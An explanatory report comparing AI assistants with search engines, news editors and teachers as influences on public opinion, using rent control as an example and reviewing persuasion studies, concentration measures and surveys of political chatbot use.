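# How AI assistants differ from search engines, editors and teachers as shapers of opinion

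## How the four sources reach and shape opinion

People form their views on contested public questions partly from sources that select and explain information for them. These sources include search engines, news editors, teachers and, more recently, AI assistants, which are products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that answer questions in conversation. An assistant consists of a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) plus the instructions, filters and tools around it. Its developer is the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour. An editor here is anyone who decides what a news outlet publishes and how, including an owner who steps in.

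The strength and concentration of this kind of influence are easy to confuse. Strength is how far one exposure, or a series of exposures, moves a person's opinion. Concentration is how few independent decision-makers set the direction in which many people's opinions move.

Rent control, meaning legal limits on what landlords may charge, is a good dispute to follow through all four sources because it is current and much of the evidence is fairly clear. Massachusetts campaigners proposed a statewide cap on yearly rent increases for the November 2026 ballot, but the state's highest court blocked the measure in June, ruling that its wording violated the state constitution, as Axios reported in *Massachusetts high court rejects rent control ballot question* (2026).

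*Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews the academic literature and concludes that controls slow rent growth in the dwellings they cover but have a wide range of adverse effects. Kholodilin's shorter *Rent Control* (2024), published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, counts the findings for each outcome. Of 65 studies, 56 found lower rents in controlled dwellings. Of 16 studies, 12 found a smaller supply of housing, and 14 of 17 found higher rents in uncontrolled dwellings. These counts weight small and large studies equally, but they show why people disagree about whether rent control works. Sitting tenants gain and newcomers tend to lose, so the answer depends on which group one considers.

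The Kent Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, a poll of US economists, shows the same split within its answers. Of the 41 who gave a view, 32 disagreed that a four-year rent freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing, 3 agreed and 6 were uncertain. Several of the doubters added that existing tenants would benefit.

### One question, four routes

A voter who types the question into a search engine gets a list of pages that other people wrote, in an order the engine chooses. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the ranking depends on the words of the query, the relevance and usability of each page, the expertise of sources, links from prominent websites, and the user's location and settings. Google says it does not design its systems to assess a page's political leaning, but the process still involves judgement. Google explains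 elsewhere that human raters compare two sets of results side by side and apply written guidelines on expertise and trustworthiness. Someone has to decide whether a university economist, a tenants' union and a landlords' association count as equally expert on rents. The searcher's wording may also affect the results. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) examined this by putting left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral versions of each query to three news search engines.

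An editor gives every reader the same story. When Zohran Mamdani won New York's mayoral election on a promise to freeze rents, Fortune (2025) wrote that "economists, universally, hate rent control" and cited a 2012 Kent Clark poll in which 2 per cent of top economists saw a positive impact on affordable housing. A month later WBUR (2025), reporting on the Massachusetts campaign for a rent cap, opened with a 59-year-old Boston landlord who has two long-standing tenants and wants the cap. Both openings may be accurate, although "universally" overstates the poll's result. The choice of opening determines whether readers first encounter economists' objections or a landlord's support.

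A teacher of economics might spend two weeks on price ceilings with a class of 25. She draws the supply and demand curves, assigns a reading on New York, marks an essay, and listens to a student whose family rents. She sees the same students each day, and in spring they take an exam on the subject. But a school board or ministry often decides whether the course covers rent control at all. *Polarization by Design* (2025) lists school curricula, public broadcasting and propaganda among the means states and parties have used to try to sway opinion.

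An assistant writes each answer for one person. A tenant who mentions her lease and a landlord who mentions his mortgage can ask the same question and read different answers, each in private. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) says that assistants differ from conventional sources because they tailor answers and use what the user has already disclosed. *Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) points out that their answers are also harder to trace. A reader could once follow an account back to an outlet with a known owner and editorial line, whereas an assistant's synthesis may or may not cite its sources. Search engines and assistants already overlap, because search engines now put AI summaries on their results pages, as *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes.

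### How an assistant's answer comes about

A developer first trains a language model on large collections of text. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and in the process acquires facts, phrases and arguments, which it stores as billions of numbers called weights. It does not yet answer questions reliably. In Timoneda's example, such a model, given the question "What is the capital of France?", is likely to continue with a similar question about Germany.

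Post-training teaches the model to reply. The developer first trains it on questions paired with good answers. In published work, between 1,000 and 13,000 pairs were enough for a model to follow instructions it had never seen. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, from best to worst. The developer trains a second model on those rankings to score answers, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly. Some developers now get part of the feedback from another language model.

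Other factors shape the assistant's answers once it is in use. The developer can use the system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the user's first message, to tell the model how to handle politics. Classifiers can block a request, and filters can alter an answer before the user sees it. Many assistants also look up web pages before they reply, a step known as retrieval, so a search engine's ranking decisions can affect their answers.

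Every step involves value choices. The selection of training text determines how many journal articles, tenants' pamphlets and landlords' newsletters the model learns from. The rules for post-training are probably a more deliberate choice, since whoever writes them has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Rent control could be treated as either. A rule-writer who treats it as an economic question will reward an answer that reports the harm to supply and gives a verdict, while one who treats it as a political question will reward an answer that sets out both sides without choosing between them. Annotators add their own judgement when they rank answers. System prompts and retrieval settings can then change the result again without retraining.

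OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution", but developers disclose only part of the process that shapes an assistant's behaviour. Timoneda notes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. Dragomir calls such processes "editorial in effect", although the people who run them are not professional editors.

### Four ways to move an opinion

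Any source can move opinion through its choice of topics and facts, its framing and its arguments. It is mostly editors and curriculum writers who choose topics, deciding, for example, that people will think about rents this week and not about wages. Users usually bring their own topics to a search engine or an assistant, though both can suggest what to ask next.

Editors can also shape opinion without writing anything false, by choosing which facts to include, and this is harder for readers to notice. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares three reports of one battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Only Fox News mentioned that US forces captured eight Iraqis, only the New York Times mentioned Iraqi anger at the Americans, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the civilian corpses in the local hospital.

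Gentzkow and colleagues define slant, which they call bias, by comparison. An outlet gathers raw facts and follows some rule for turning them into reports. Rule A is to the right of rule B if switching from B to A would move readers' opinions to the right while they still believed the outlet was following B. One outlet can be to the left or right of another, but except in special cases, such as outright falsehood, there is no fixed point from which to call a report unbiased. The same difficulty applies to assistants. An answer on rent control that starts with housing supply and one that starts with sitting tenants can both be true, and the definition does not identify either as neutral.

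Assistants choose facts whenever they summarise research, and they can also get the facts wrong in a consistent direction. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models for the direction of the effect in each of 878 published findings where pro-government and pro-market thinking predict different results. Proprietary models were right on 72.5 per cent of the findings that matched the pro-government prediction and 64.1 per cent of those that matched the pro-market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the pro-government findings, while two Claude models were slightly more accurate on the pro-market ones. Matching the questions for difficulty narrowed the average gap across all models only from 10.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

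The test makes a model pick one of four labels, which is quite different from answering a tenant's question. The published findings also fell on the pro-government side 57.7 per cent of the time, and the models' predictions closely matched that share, so part of the gap may reflect a learned expectation about how economics papers turn out rather than a political lean. A user who relies on a wrong prediction is misled in the same direction whatever the cause.

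Framing is how a source presents the facts it has chosen. According to the communication scholar Robert Entman, to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ..." (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). A source can describe the same law as "a price ceiling on housing" or "protection against sudden rent rises", and each description suggests a different judgment of it.

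Arguing is the open way to influence opinion. US newspapers take positions on ballot propositions, and Puglisi and Snyder (2015) used those positions in *Balanced US Press* to place papers on a political scale. Some teachers argue a case and others hold back. A list of search results can only contain other people's arguments, but an assistant can argue at length and respond to a user's particular objections. Its default answer, given to an ordinary question when nobody has told it to persuade, may contain no open argument, in which case any slant is in the facts and the framing.

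### Strength and concentration

A gifted teacher may permanently change how a student thinks about markets, but she reaches perhaps a hundred students a year, and the teacher in the next room may lean the other way. Suppose a search engine that handles most of a country's queries ranks critics of rent control one line higher than a rival search engine would. Each searcher's opinion may shift slightly or not at all, but any shifts go in the same direction, which one company's ranking team set, perhaps without noticing.

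Researchers measure how strongly a message shifts opinion by comparing people who read it with a control group who did not. Both groups rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with a claim such as "the city should cap rents". If average agreement rises from 50 to 56 among those who read the message and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the percentage-point shift is 5. This average could mean that the message moved everyone by 5 points, or that it moved one person in ten by 50 and the rest not at all.

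Studies with other scales report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers to the rent question have an SD of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD, which would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution past about 8 per cent of the population. Studies of voting often use the persuasion rate instead, which is the share of people a message persuades among those who were exposed to it and not already convinced.

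For concentration, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and comes close to 0 for many small sources. Take four sources with 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the audience:

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

Some authors multiply the index by 10,000, so 0.42 becomes 4,200. The largest source accounts for 0.36 of the 0.42. The index should count decision-makers rather than brand names. If the sources with 20 and 10 per cent both run on one developer's model and follow its defaults, they count as a single source with 30 per cent, and the index rises to 0.46.

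The index (H) can also be used to estimate how far the sources shift public opinion overall. If each source pushes its own audience 5 points left or right, at random and independently of the others, pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the typical net push on the whole public is 5 × √H points. That is 5 points under a monopoly, about 3.2 with the four sources above, and less than 0.2 with a thousand sources with equal audiences.

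That calculation depends heavily on the sources being independent. If the leans of any two sources have a correlation of r, then r + (1 − r)H replaces H, and if r is 0.5, even the thousand small sources produce a net push of about 3.5 points. Teachers who share a textbook may amount to fewer independent sources than their number suggests, and so may developers who train on much the same web text.

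The table sets the four sources side by side on the features that bear on strength or concentration.

| Feature | Search engine | News editor | Teacher | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone who uses the engine | The outlet's audience | One or a few classes a year | Anyone who uses the product |
| What the person gets | A ranked list of other people's pages, sometimes with an AI summary | Finished stories, the same for all readers | Lessons, readings and marked work over months | One written answer, with or without cited pages |
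| Conversation | New queries | Letters and comments | Discussion in class | Follow-up questions at any point |
| Personalization | Location, settings and search history | Little within one edition | The teacher's knowledge of each student | What the user has disclosed or the system infers |
| Who raises the question | The user | The editor | The curriculum and the teacher, sometimes a student | Usually the user |
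| What trust can rest on | The engine's reputation and that of the listed sites | The outlet's name and record | Personal acquaintance and the school's authority | The developer's reputation, the manner of the answer, any cited pages |
| What a person can check for slant | Other results and other engines | Rival outlets | Textbooks, classmates, parents | Cited pages, other assistants, further questions |
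| Public record of value choices | Guidelines for raters, general accounts of ranking | Editorials, and at some outlets a code of practice | The official curriculum | Published rules of conduct from some developers |
| Who decides | The company that runs the engine | Owners and editors of each outlet | Individual teachers, within limits that boards or ministries set | The developer, and businesses that build on its model |

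## What studies of search rankings, news outlets and classrooms have found

People who watch a conservative news channel are more conservative than people who don't, but many held those views before they started watching. People also choose newspapers and colleges partly by outlook. To measure how much a source changes minds, researchers need to compare groups whose exposure to it wasn't determined by their own preferences. Some researchers assign people at random, while others look for accidents, such as a cable company adding a channel in one town but not in the next.

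### The persuasion rate

These studies report their effects in several units, and economists often convert them into the persuasion rate, f:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

The treatment group (T) has access to a message, and the control group (C) has less access or none. In the two groups, yT and yC are the shares that end up supporting the message's position, and eT and eC are the shares that actually read, watched or heard the message. The share that would support the position without any exposure is y0, which equals yC if nobody in the control group was exposed to the message.

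Suppose a campaign posts a leaflet in favour of rent control to one set of households, and 43 per cent of them then support it, against 40 per cent of households that got nothing. If everyone who received the leaflet read it, f is 0.03 / 1 × 1 / 0.60 = 0.05, meaning the leaflet persuaded 5 per cent of the people it could have persuaded. If only half of them read it, the exposure difference is 50 points, and f is 0.03 / 0.5 × 1 / 0.60 = 0.10, because half as many readers produced the same gain. The rate is a net figure, so a message that wins over eight people and repels three counts as having persuaded five.

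### Search rankings

The best-known evidence on search comes from five experiments that the psychologist Robert Epstein published with Ronald Robertson in 2015. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, reprints the paper in full. Four of the experiments used Australia's 2010 election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because American participants would know little about either candidate. Participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, listed six to a screen, and only the order varied. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard at the top, another saw those most favourable to Abbott, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. All participants then said again whom they would vote for.

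In the largest of these experiments, conducted online with 2,100 Americans, two groups totalling 1,400 people saw search results in a slanted order. The number of them choosing the promoted candidate rose from 701 before searching to 961 afterwards, a relative increase of 37.1 per cent. Support rose by 18.6 percentage points, from about 50 to 69 per cent, which is still a lot for an average of five minutes' searching.

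The effect was much smaller among people who knew the candidates. During India's 2014 general election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters and showed them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters rated their familiarity with the candidates at around 8 out of 10, compared with 1.9 for the Americans. The number who supported the promoted candidates rose from 728 to 805, a relative increase of 10.6 per cent but a shift of only 3.6 percentage points.

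The net gain of 77 is the 133 people who moved to the promoted candidate minus the 56 who moved away. No group in India saw a neutral order, so it is hard to know how many of these people would have changed their answers after a few minutes of any reading. Epstein and Robertson also report an increase of 19.8 per cent, which they reach by dropping the 56. They reason that a search engine with detailed profiles of its users could avoid showing a slanted order to people likely to react against it. Perhaps it could, but Epstein and Robertson identified the 56 only after seeing them react.

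Searching in a mock election differs from ordinary searching in several ways, most of which probably make the effect look larger. The participants had a task, a closed set of pages and, in the Australian experiments, almost no prior opinions. In the large American experiment, people who said they knew the candidates well moved about half as much as those who did not (19.3 against 38.7 per cent). The rankings were also extreme, with at least five of the six results on the first screen favouring one candidate. A real engine that ranks by relevance and links would rarely sort pages so neatly by side. Most real searches are also for simple facts. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, acknowledges this but argues that regularly finding correct facts at the top teaches people to trust high-ranking results on open questions too.

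The effect could fade or grow over time. Participants voted again as soon as they had finished searching, and Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be temporary. But a real voter might see similar rankings for months, and another 2025 paper from the group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts.

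Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race. They multiply the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the relative increase in support. If 80 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of those are undecided, and support increases by 25 per cent, the margin is 2 points. With the increase they measured in India, it is about 0.8 points. That could still decide a very close election if every undecided voter searched for the candidates and saw the slanted order.

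In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) later applied the same design to artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, and found relative increases of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent. They screened out anyone who reported strong beliefs on the topic. The data for at least the first two topics date from 2016. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) reported an earlier replication with 3,600 people in 39 countries and tested changes to the results page that might weaken the effect.

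It is less clear why rankings have this effect. The 2017 paper attributes it largely to people giving more weight to whatever is higher on a list. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave 364 people with mild views ten search results on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Five results supported each side. Some participants saw the two sides mixed, while others saw all five results for one side first.

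Seventy per cent of participants changed their view by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the amount of change did not differ reliably between the orders. In a Bayesian test, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. People did move further towards the claim when more of the pages they clicked on supported it (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from each side, it made no difference which side came first.

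The main test had a weakness, though, because it measured how far people moved but not in which direction. When Draws and colleagues looked at direction in the most slanted condition, people whose list began with supporting pages had moved 0.50 points towards the claim, and people whose list began with opposing pages had moved 0.17 points away from it. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. Also, more than half of the participants answered the same question, about obesity.

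The two sets of findings are compatible if a ranking influences opinion mainly by determining which pages people open. Many searchers will come across both sides when ten balanced results fit on one screen, but most will stop before they reach the second side when 30 results are sorted by side over five screens. In the standard ranking condition of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), people's impression of the promoted candidate barely changed (from 7.10 to 6.90 out of 10), but their impression of the rival fell from 7.07 to 4.42. They had probably read a good deal of criticism of the rival and very little of the promoted candidate.

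How far attitudes move also depends on the topic. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) reused some of the search results from Draws and colleagues in an experiment with 483 people, adding immigration, gun control and abortion as topics. Attitudes moved less on these three than on milder questions such as the safety of mobile phone radiation. Participants also listened to an AI-generated podcast, and every results page carried an AI summary, so it is hard to isolate the effect of ranking. But the experiment suggests that findings on zoos and foreign elections are a poor guide to how far people will move on the issues that divide them most.

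### News outlets

Much of the evidence on news comes from real votes, which is a great advantage over the search experiments. Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996 and by November 2000 was on cable in about 20 per cent of US towns. Whether a town got the channel depended a good deal on when its cable company signed a contract. AT&T Broadband carried it in 32.5 per cent of the towns it served, but Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5 per cent. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News was available. It found no such difference between the same towns in elections before the channel existed.

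"The Fox News Effect" estimates that the channel gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, which was probably decisive in the close 2000 election. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed people's general outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate. Turnout rose too, especially in Democratic districts. Part of the effect therefore came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the persuasion rate counts them together with people who changed sides.

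The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. When viewers were defined as people who told a survey they had watched any Fox News in the past week, the channel convinced between 3 and 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers. A stricter measure, from viewing diaries, counted only people who had watched for at least half an hour without a break. This audience was several times smaller, which made eT − eC smaller too. Dividing the same change in votes by this smaller difference gave a higher rate of 11 to 28 per cent.

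Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40 per cent of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had treated as having no Fox News did have it. With corrected data, the estimated gain is 0.26 to 0.36 points. DellaVigna and Kaplan report that an early draft of their paper found no effect. An effect seems fairly well established, because Martin and Yurukoglu found one by a quite different method, but its size in 2000 is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

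Martin and Yurukoglu's method relies on channel numbers. People watch a channel more when its number is 25 than when it is 65, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever number was free. A lower number for Fox News led to about 2.5 more minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people it induced to watch. The channel's number did not predict how areas had voted in 1996 or how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox News. It should have predicted both if cable companies had given Fox News lower numbers in places that already liked it. The same test for MSNBC, which later moved to the left, gave an imprecise estimate near zero.

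They then built a model in which slanted news changes viewers' politics and their politics change what they watch. According to the model, taking Fox News off the air would have lowered the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew as the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved further right. The later figures depend much more on the model's assumptions than the channel-position result does, but they illustrate how a source with a modest effect in one year could have a large one over a decade. A single-session experiment cannot detect that kind of long-term effect.

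The channel's effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that it should have if viewers had learned to discount the channel's coverage as its politics became familiar. Competition seemed to reduce the effect, which was smaller in towns with more cable channels. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could influence elections substantially more if fewer owners controlled it. Epstein and Robertson make a related argument about search, where candidates have no rival engine of similar size through which to respond.

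In a field experiment before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (*Does the Media Matter?*, 2009) gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to either the Washington Post, which leans left, or the Washington Times, which leans right. Both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate, so knowing a paper's slant was not enough to predict which way its readers would move. Both papers may have had this effect because the news that autumn was bad for Republicans whichever paper reported it.

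Editors may also have less freedom to choose a slant than their position suggests. In 2010 Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the slant of US newspapers by how closely their wording matched phrases that Republicans or Democrats in Congress preferred. A paper's slant tended to match the politics of its area, and its readers explained much more of that slant than its owner did. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, still cite this as the standard finding. If it holds generally, thousands of local audiences help set the direction of newspaper influence, even when a few chains own the papers.

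Cable news may be an exception. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News would have attracted more viewers if it had been much more centrist, so demand cannot fully explain its politics. There are too few cable news channels to test statistically whether owners explain the rest.

### Teachers and curricula

Good causal evidence on teaching is scarcer, partly because governments rarely change what some students learn while leaving others alone. China did so from 2004 to 2010, when it introduced new school textbooks province by province, openly aiming to shape students' political views. In each province, students who started senior high school just before the change used the old books, and those who started a year later used the new ones.

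*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared these year groups across provinces. Students who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, and their views on democracy had also changed as the reform intended. The university is one of the most selective in the country, so its students had probably studied the books harder than most. Some may also have learned which answers were expected of them.

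Individual teachers' politics seem to matter less, at least in American colleges. In *Indoctrination U.?*, Mariani and Hewitt (2008) examined whether students' political orientation changed more between their first and final years when the faculty leaned further to one side. Most students' orientation did not change, and faculty ideology did not predict the changes among the rest. This evidence is weaker than the Chinese study's, because students choose their colleges and an average across a faculty can hide the effect of one memorable professor.

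The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but official content plausibly has more effect than a teacher's private opinions. Students read the textbook for years and sit exams on it, and every classroom in the province uses the same one. A professor's views may come up only now and then, and the next professor may disagree.

### Comparing the results

Persuasion rates put four of the results above in the same units. For the search experiments, the rate below is the net number of people the promoted side gained, divided by the number who did not already favour it.

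| Study | What differed | Outcome | Shift in points | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein, Australian election | Order of 30 web pages | Mock vote, minutes later | 18.6 | 37% |
| Epstein, Indian election | Order of 30 web pages | Stated vote, minutes later | 3.6 | 5% |
| Epstein and Li, artificial intelligence | Order of 30 web pages | Stated opinion, minutes later | 12.6 | 25% |
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Fox News on local cable | Votes in the 2000 election | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3–8% or 11–28% |

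The last column shows a higher figure for five minutes with a mock search engine than for years of Fox News, but the two are hard to compare. People stating a preference between two foreign politicians have nothing at stake and face no competing influences, whereas a real vote follows a long campaign in which friends, advertisements and other channels also influence voters. The experiments also recruited people who were undecided or had no strong views, while the Fox News figures cover all non-Republican viewers, many of whom were loyal Democrats.

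The comparison groups differ too. In most of the search experiments, the control group could read the same pages in a more neutral order. People without Fox News still had CNN and the broadcast networks, and the Chinese students who didn't get the new textbooks had used older ones that also had political content. Each study therefore measures the effect of replacing one source with another, and a different comparison might have produced a different result.

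Schooling is the hardest to fit into the formula. The formula treats exposure as something people either had or did not have, but a curriculum lasts for years. Dividing its effect by the number of lessons would not give the effect of one lesson, since the effects of teaching may build up or fade. Attitude surveys add another problem, because researchers must choose the point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at which a student counts as persuaded. A different cut-off can change the share of students a textbook appears to have persuaded.

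Studies are safer to compare when they measure the same outcome over the same timescale. Most experiments on AI assistants record survey answers soon after a conversation, so the search experiments are their closest match among the older sources. DellaVigna and Kaplan examined votes in places that had gained access to Fox News by accident. No study has yet done the same for an AI assistant.

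## How many people use assistants for politics, and how much

Even if an assistant shifted each user's opinion by several points, its effect on a country would depend on how many people asked it about politics and how much time they spent on it. Both figures are much smaller than those for assistant use overall.

### From general use to news

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots, the usual survey term for AI assistants. About a quarter use them daily, Good Morning America reported from an earlier Pew survey. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, about four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, but only 13 per cent used them to get news.

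The broadest international figures on news come from the *Digital News Report* (2026) by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for the report. According to its chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news.

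Many of these users seem to ask the assistant about stories they have already seen elsewhere. Forty-two per cent said they ask it follow-up questions and 33 per cent ask it whether a news source is reliable, while 35 per cent use it to get the latest news. An editor may therefore still choose the topic, with the assistant influencing how the reader interprets it.

Use of assistants for news is highest among the young (17 per cent in the youngest age group, 5 per cent in the oldest) and among people who are extremely interested in news (19 per cent, against 7 per cent of those who are not very interested). It is also above average on the far left and the far right. Committed news followers are probably hard to influence, like the people in the search experiments who already knew the candidates. Younger users may have less settled opinions, so they could be easier to influence.

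### Why estimates for the midterms differ so widely

Between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Pew found 8 per cent when it asked 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026 whether they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. The National Conference on Citizenship, a civic organisation, and researchers from the Carter Center found 40 per cent by counting anyone who had used AI for at least one election task. Lebanon24's Arabic-language news report *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* adds that 25 per cent had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14 per cent two weeks earlier.

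Other surveys fall between these two or slightly above them. In a May survey of registered voters by Change Research, 15 per cent said they planned to look for political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. A survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that 20 per cent used AI tools for politics, elections and voting, according to Independent en Español's *¿Puede la IA ayudarte a votar?*. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56 per cent of adults said they never used chatbots to get information about politics, so up to 44 per cent did so at least occasionally.

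| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,273 adults | Currently using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research, in Caucus AI | 1,892 registered voters | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Political consultants' foundation, in Independent en Español | Americans | Using AI tools for politics, elections and voting | 20% |
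| National Conference on Citizenship, in Lebanon24 | Americans | Using AI for at least one election task | 40% |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults | Ever using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | Up to 44% |

The narrowest question produced the lowest figure. A person who once asked ChatGPT how tariffs work would count toward Verasight's 44 per cent but not Pew's 8 per cent. Someone who used an AI search tool to look up a polling place could count as having done an election task and still truthfully tell Pew that she was not using a chatbot. People also remember more when an interviewer names specific tasks than when they must think of examples themselves.

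The cut-off for "use" can change the result even within one survey. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 2 per cent of adults said they often got news from chatbots, 7 per cent sometimes, 16 per cent rarely and 75 per cent never. The share of users could accurately be given as 2, 9 or 25 per cent, depending on whether it includes people who answered "sometimes" or "rarely".

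Percentages of chatbot users are easy to mistake for percentages of the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had asked for information relevant to their vote. Good Morning America made the opposite mistake with Pew's February survey, which found that 42 per cent of adults search for information with chatbots. The programme reported this as 42 per cent of chatbot users, which would be only about 21 per cent of adults.

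Pew's 8 per cent is probably the best estimate of deliberate, current use for the 2026 elections, since Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses. Change Research recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, which may bring in more people who are comfortable with new technology. The higher figures are still useful as rough estimates of how many people have ever used AI for something political.

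### How much of the conversation is political

Surveys that count users provide little information about how often they discuss politics, but developers can measure this from their records. Anthropic, Claude's developer, analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026) dates that week to 21–27 September. About 5.75 per cent of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including coursework, policy research and questions about government services. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent, or some 25 conversations, the user asked whom or what to vote for.

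The last figure seems to conflict with Pew's survey, in which 40 per cent of people using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions on how to vote. That is about 3 per cent of all adults, or 6 per cent of chatbot users. But Pew counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. If 100 chatbot users each have ten conversations a week, they have 8,000 in the eight weeks before an election. If six of them each ask for voting advice once, that is less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and most would probably ask close to the vote, well after Anthropic took its sample.

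Political use rose sharply as the 2026 US midterms approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in September. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis that also relied on Anthropic's data, likewise found more political questions near elections, and more requests for information than for recommendations. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and Anthropic decided what counted as political.

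Yale researchers had about 2,500 weekly chatbot users talk to one of four assistants before the midterms, and 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's newspaper report *دراسة أميركية*. This suggests that many users are willing to ask for voting advice, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so unprompted, because people behave differently when a study has drawn their attention to the election.

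Which contests people ask about matters as much as how often they ask. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters told NPR in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that they relied on chatbots for local races with little news coverage. Voters may also know little about the details of a ballot measure on rent control, for example, which probably makes them easier to persuade.

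### Hours with a teacher, the news and an assistant

A rough calculation shows how little time most people spend on politics with an assistant. Assume that a regular user has ten conversations a week, that each takes five minutes, and that Anthropic's 5.75 per cent applies to this user throughout the year:

520 conversations × 0.0575 × 5 minutes ≈ 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours a year

Conversations about elections and voting, at 0.51 per cent, take up about 13 minutes of that. The table compares this with a student who has a daily social studies lesson and a viewer who watches half an hour of television news every evening. Apart from the 5.75 per cent, the inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

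| Exposure | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Social studies lessons | 45 minutes on each of 180 school days | 135 |
| A two-week unit on rent control | Ten of those lessons | 7.5 |
| Television news | 30 minutes every day | About 180 |
| Assistant, regular user | 10 five-minute conversations a week, 5.75% of them political | 2.5 |
| Assistant, heavy user | 35 five-minute conversations a week, 5.75% of them political | 8.7 |

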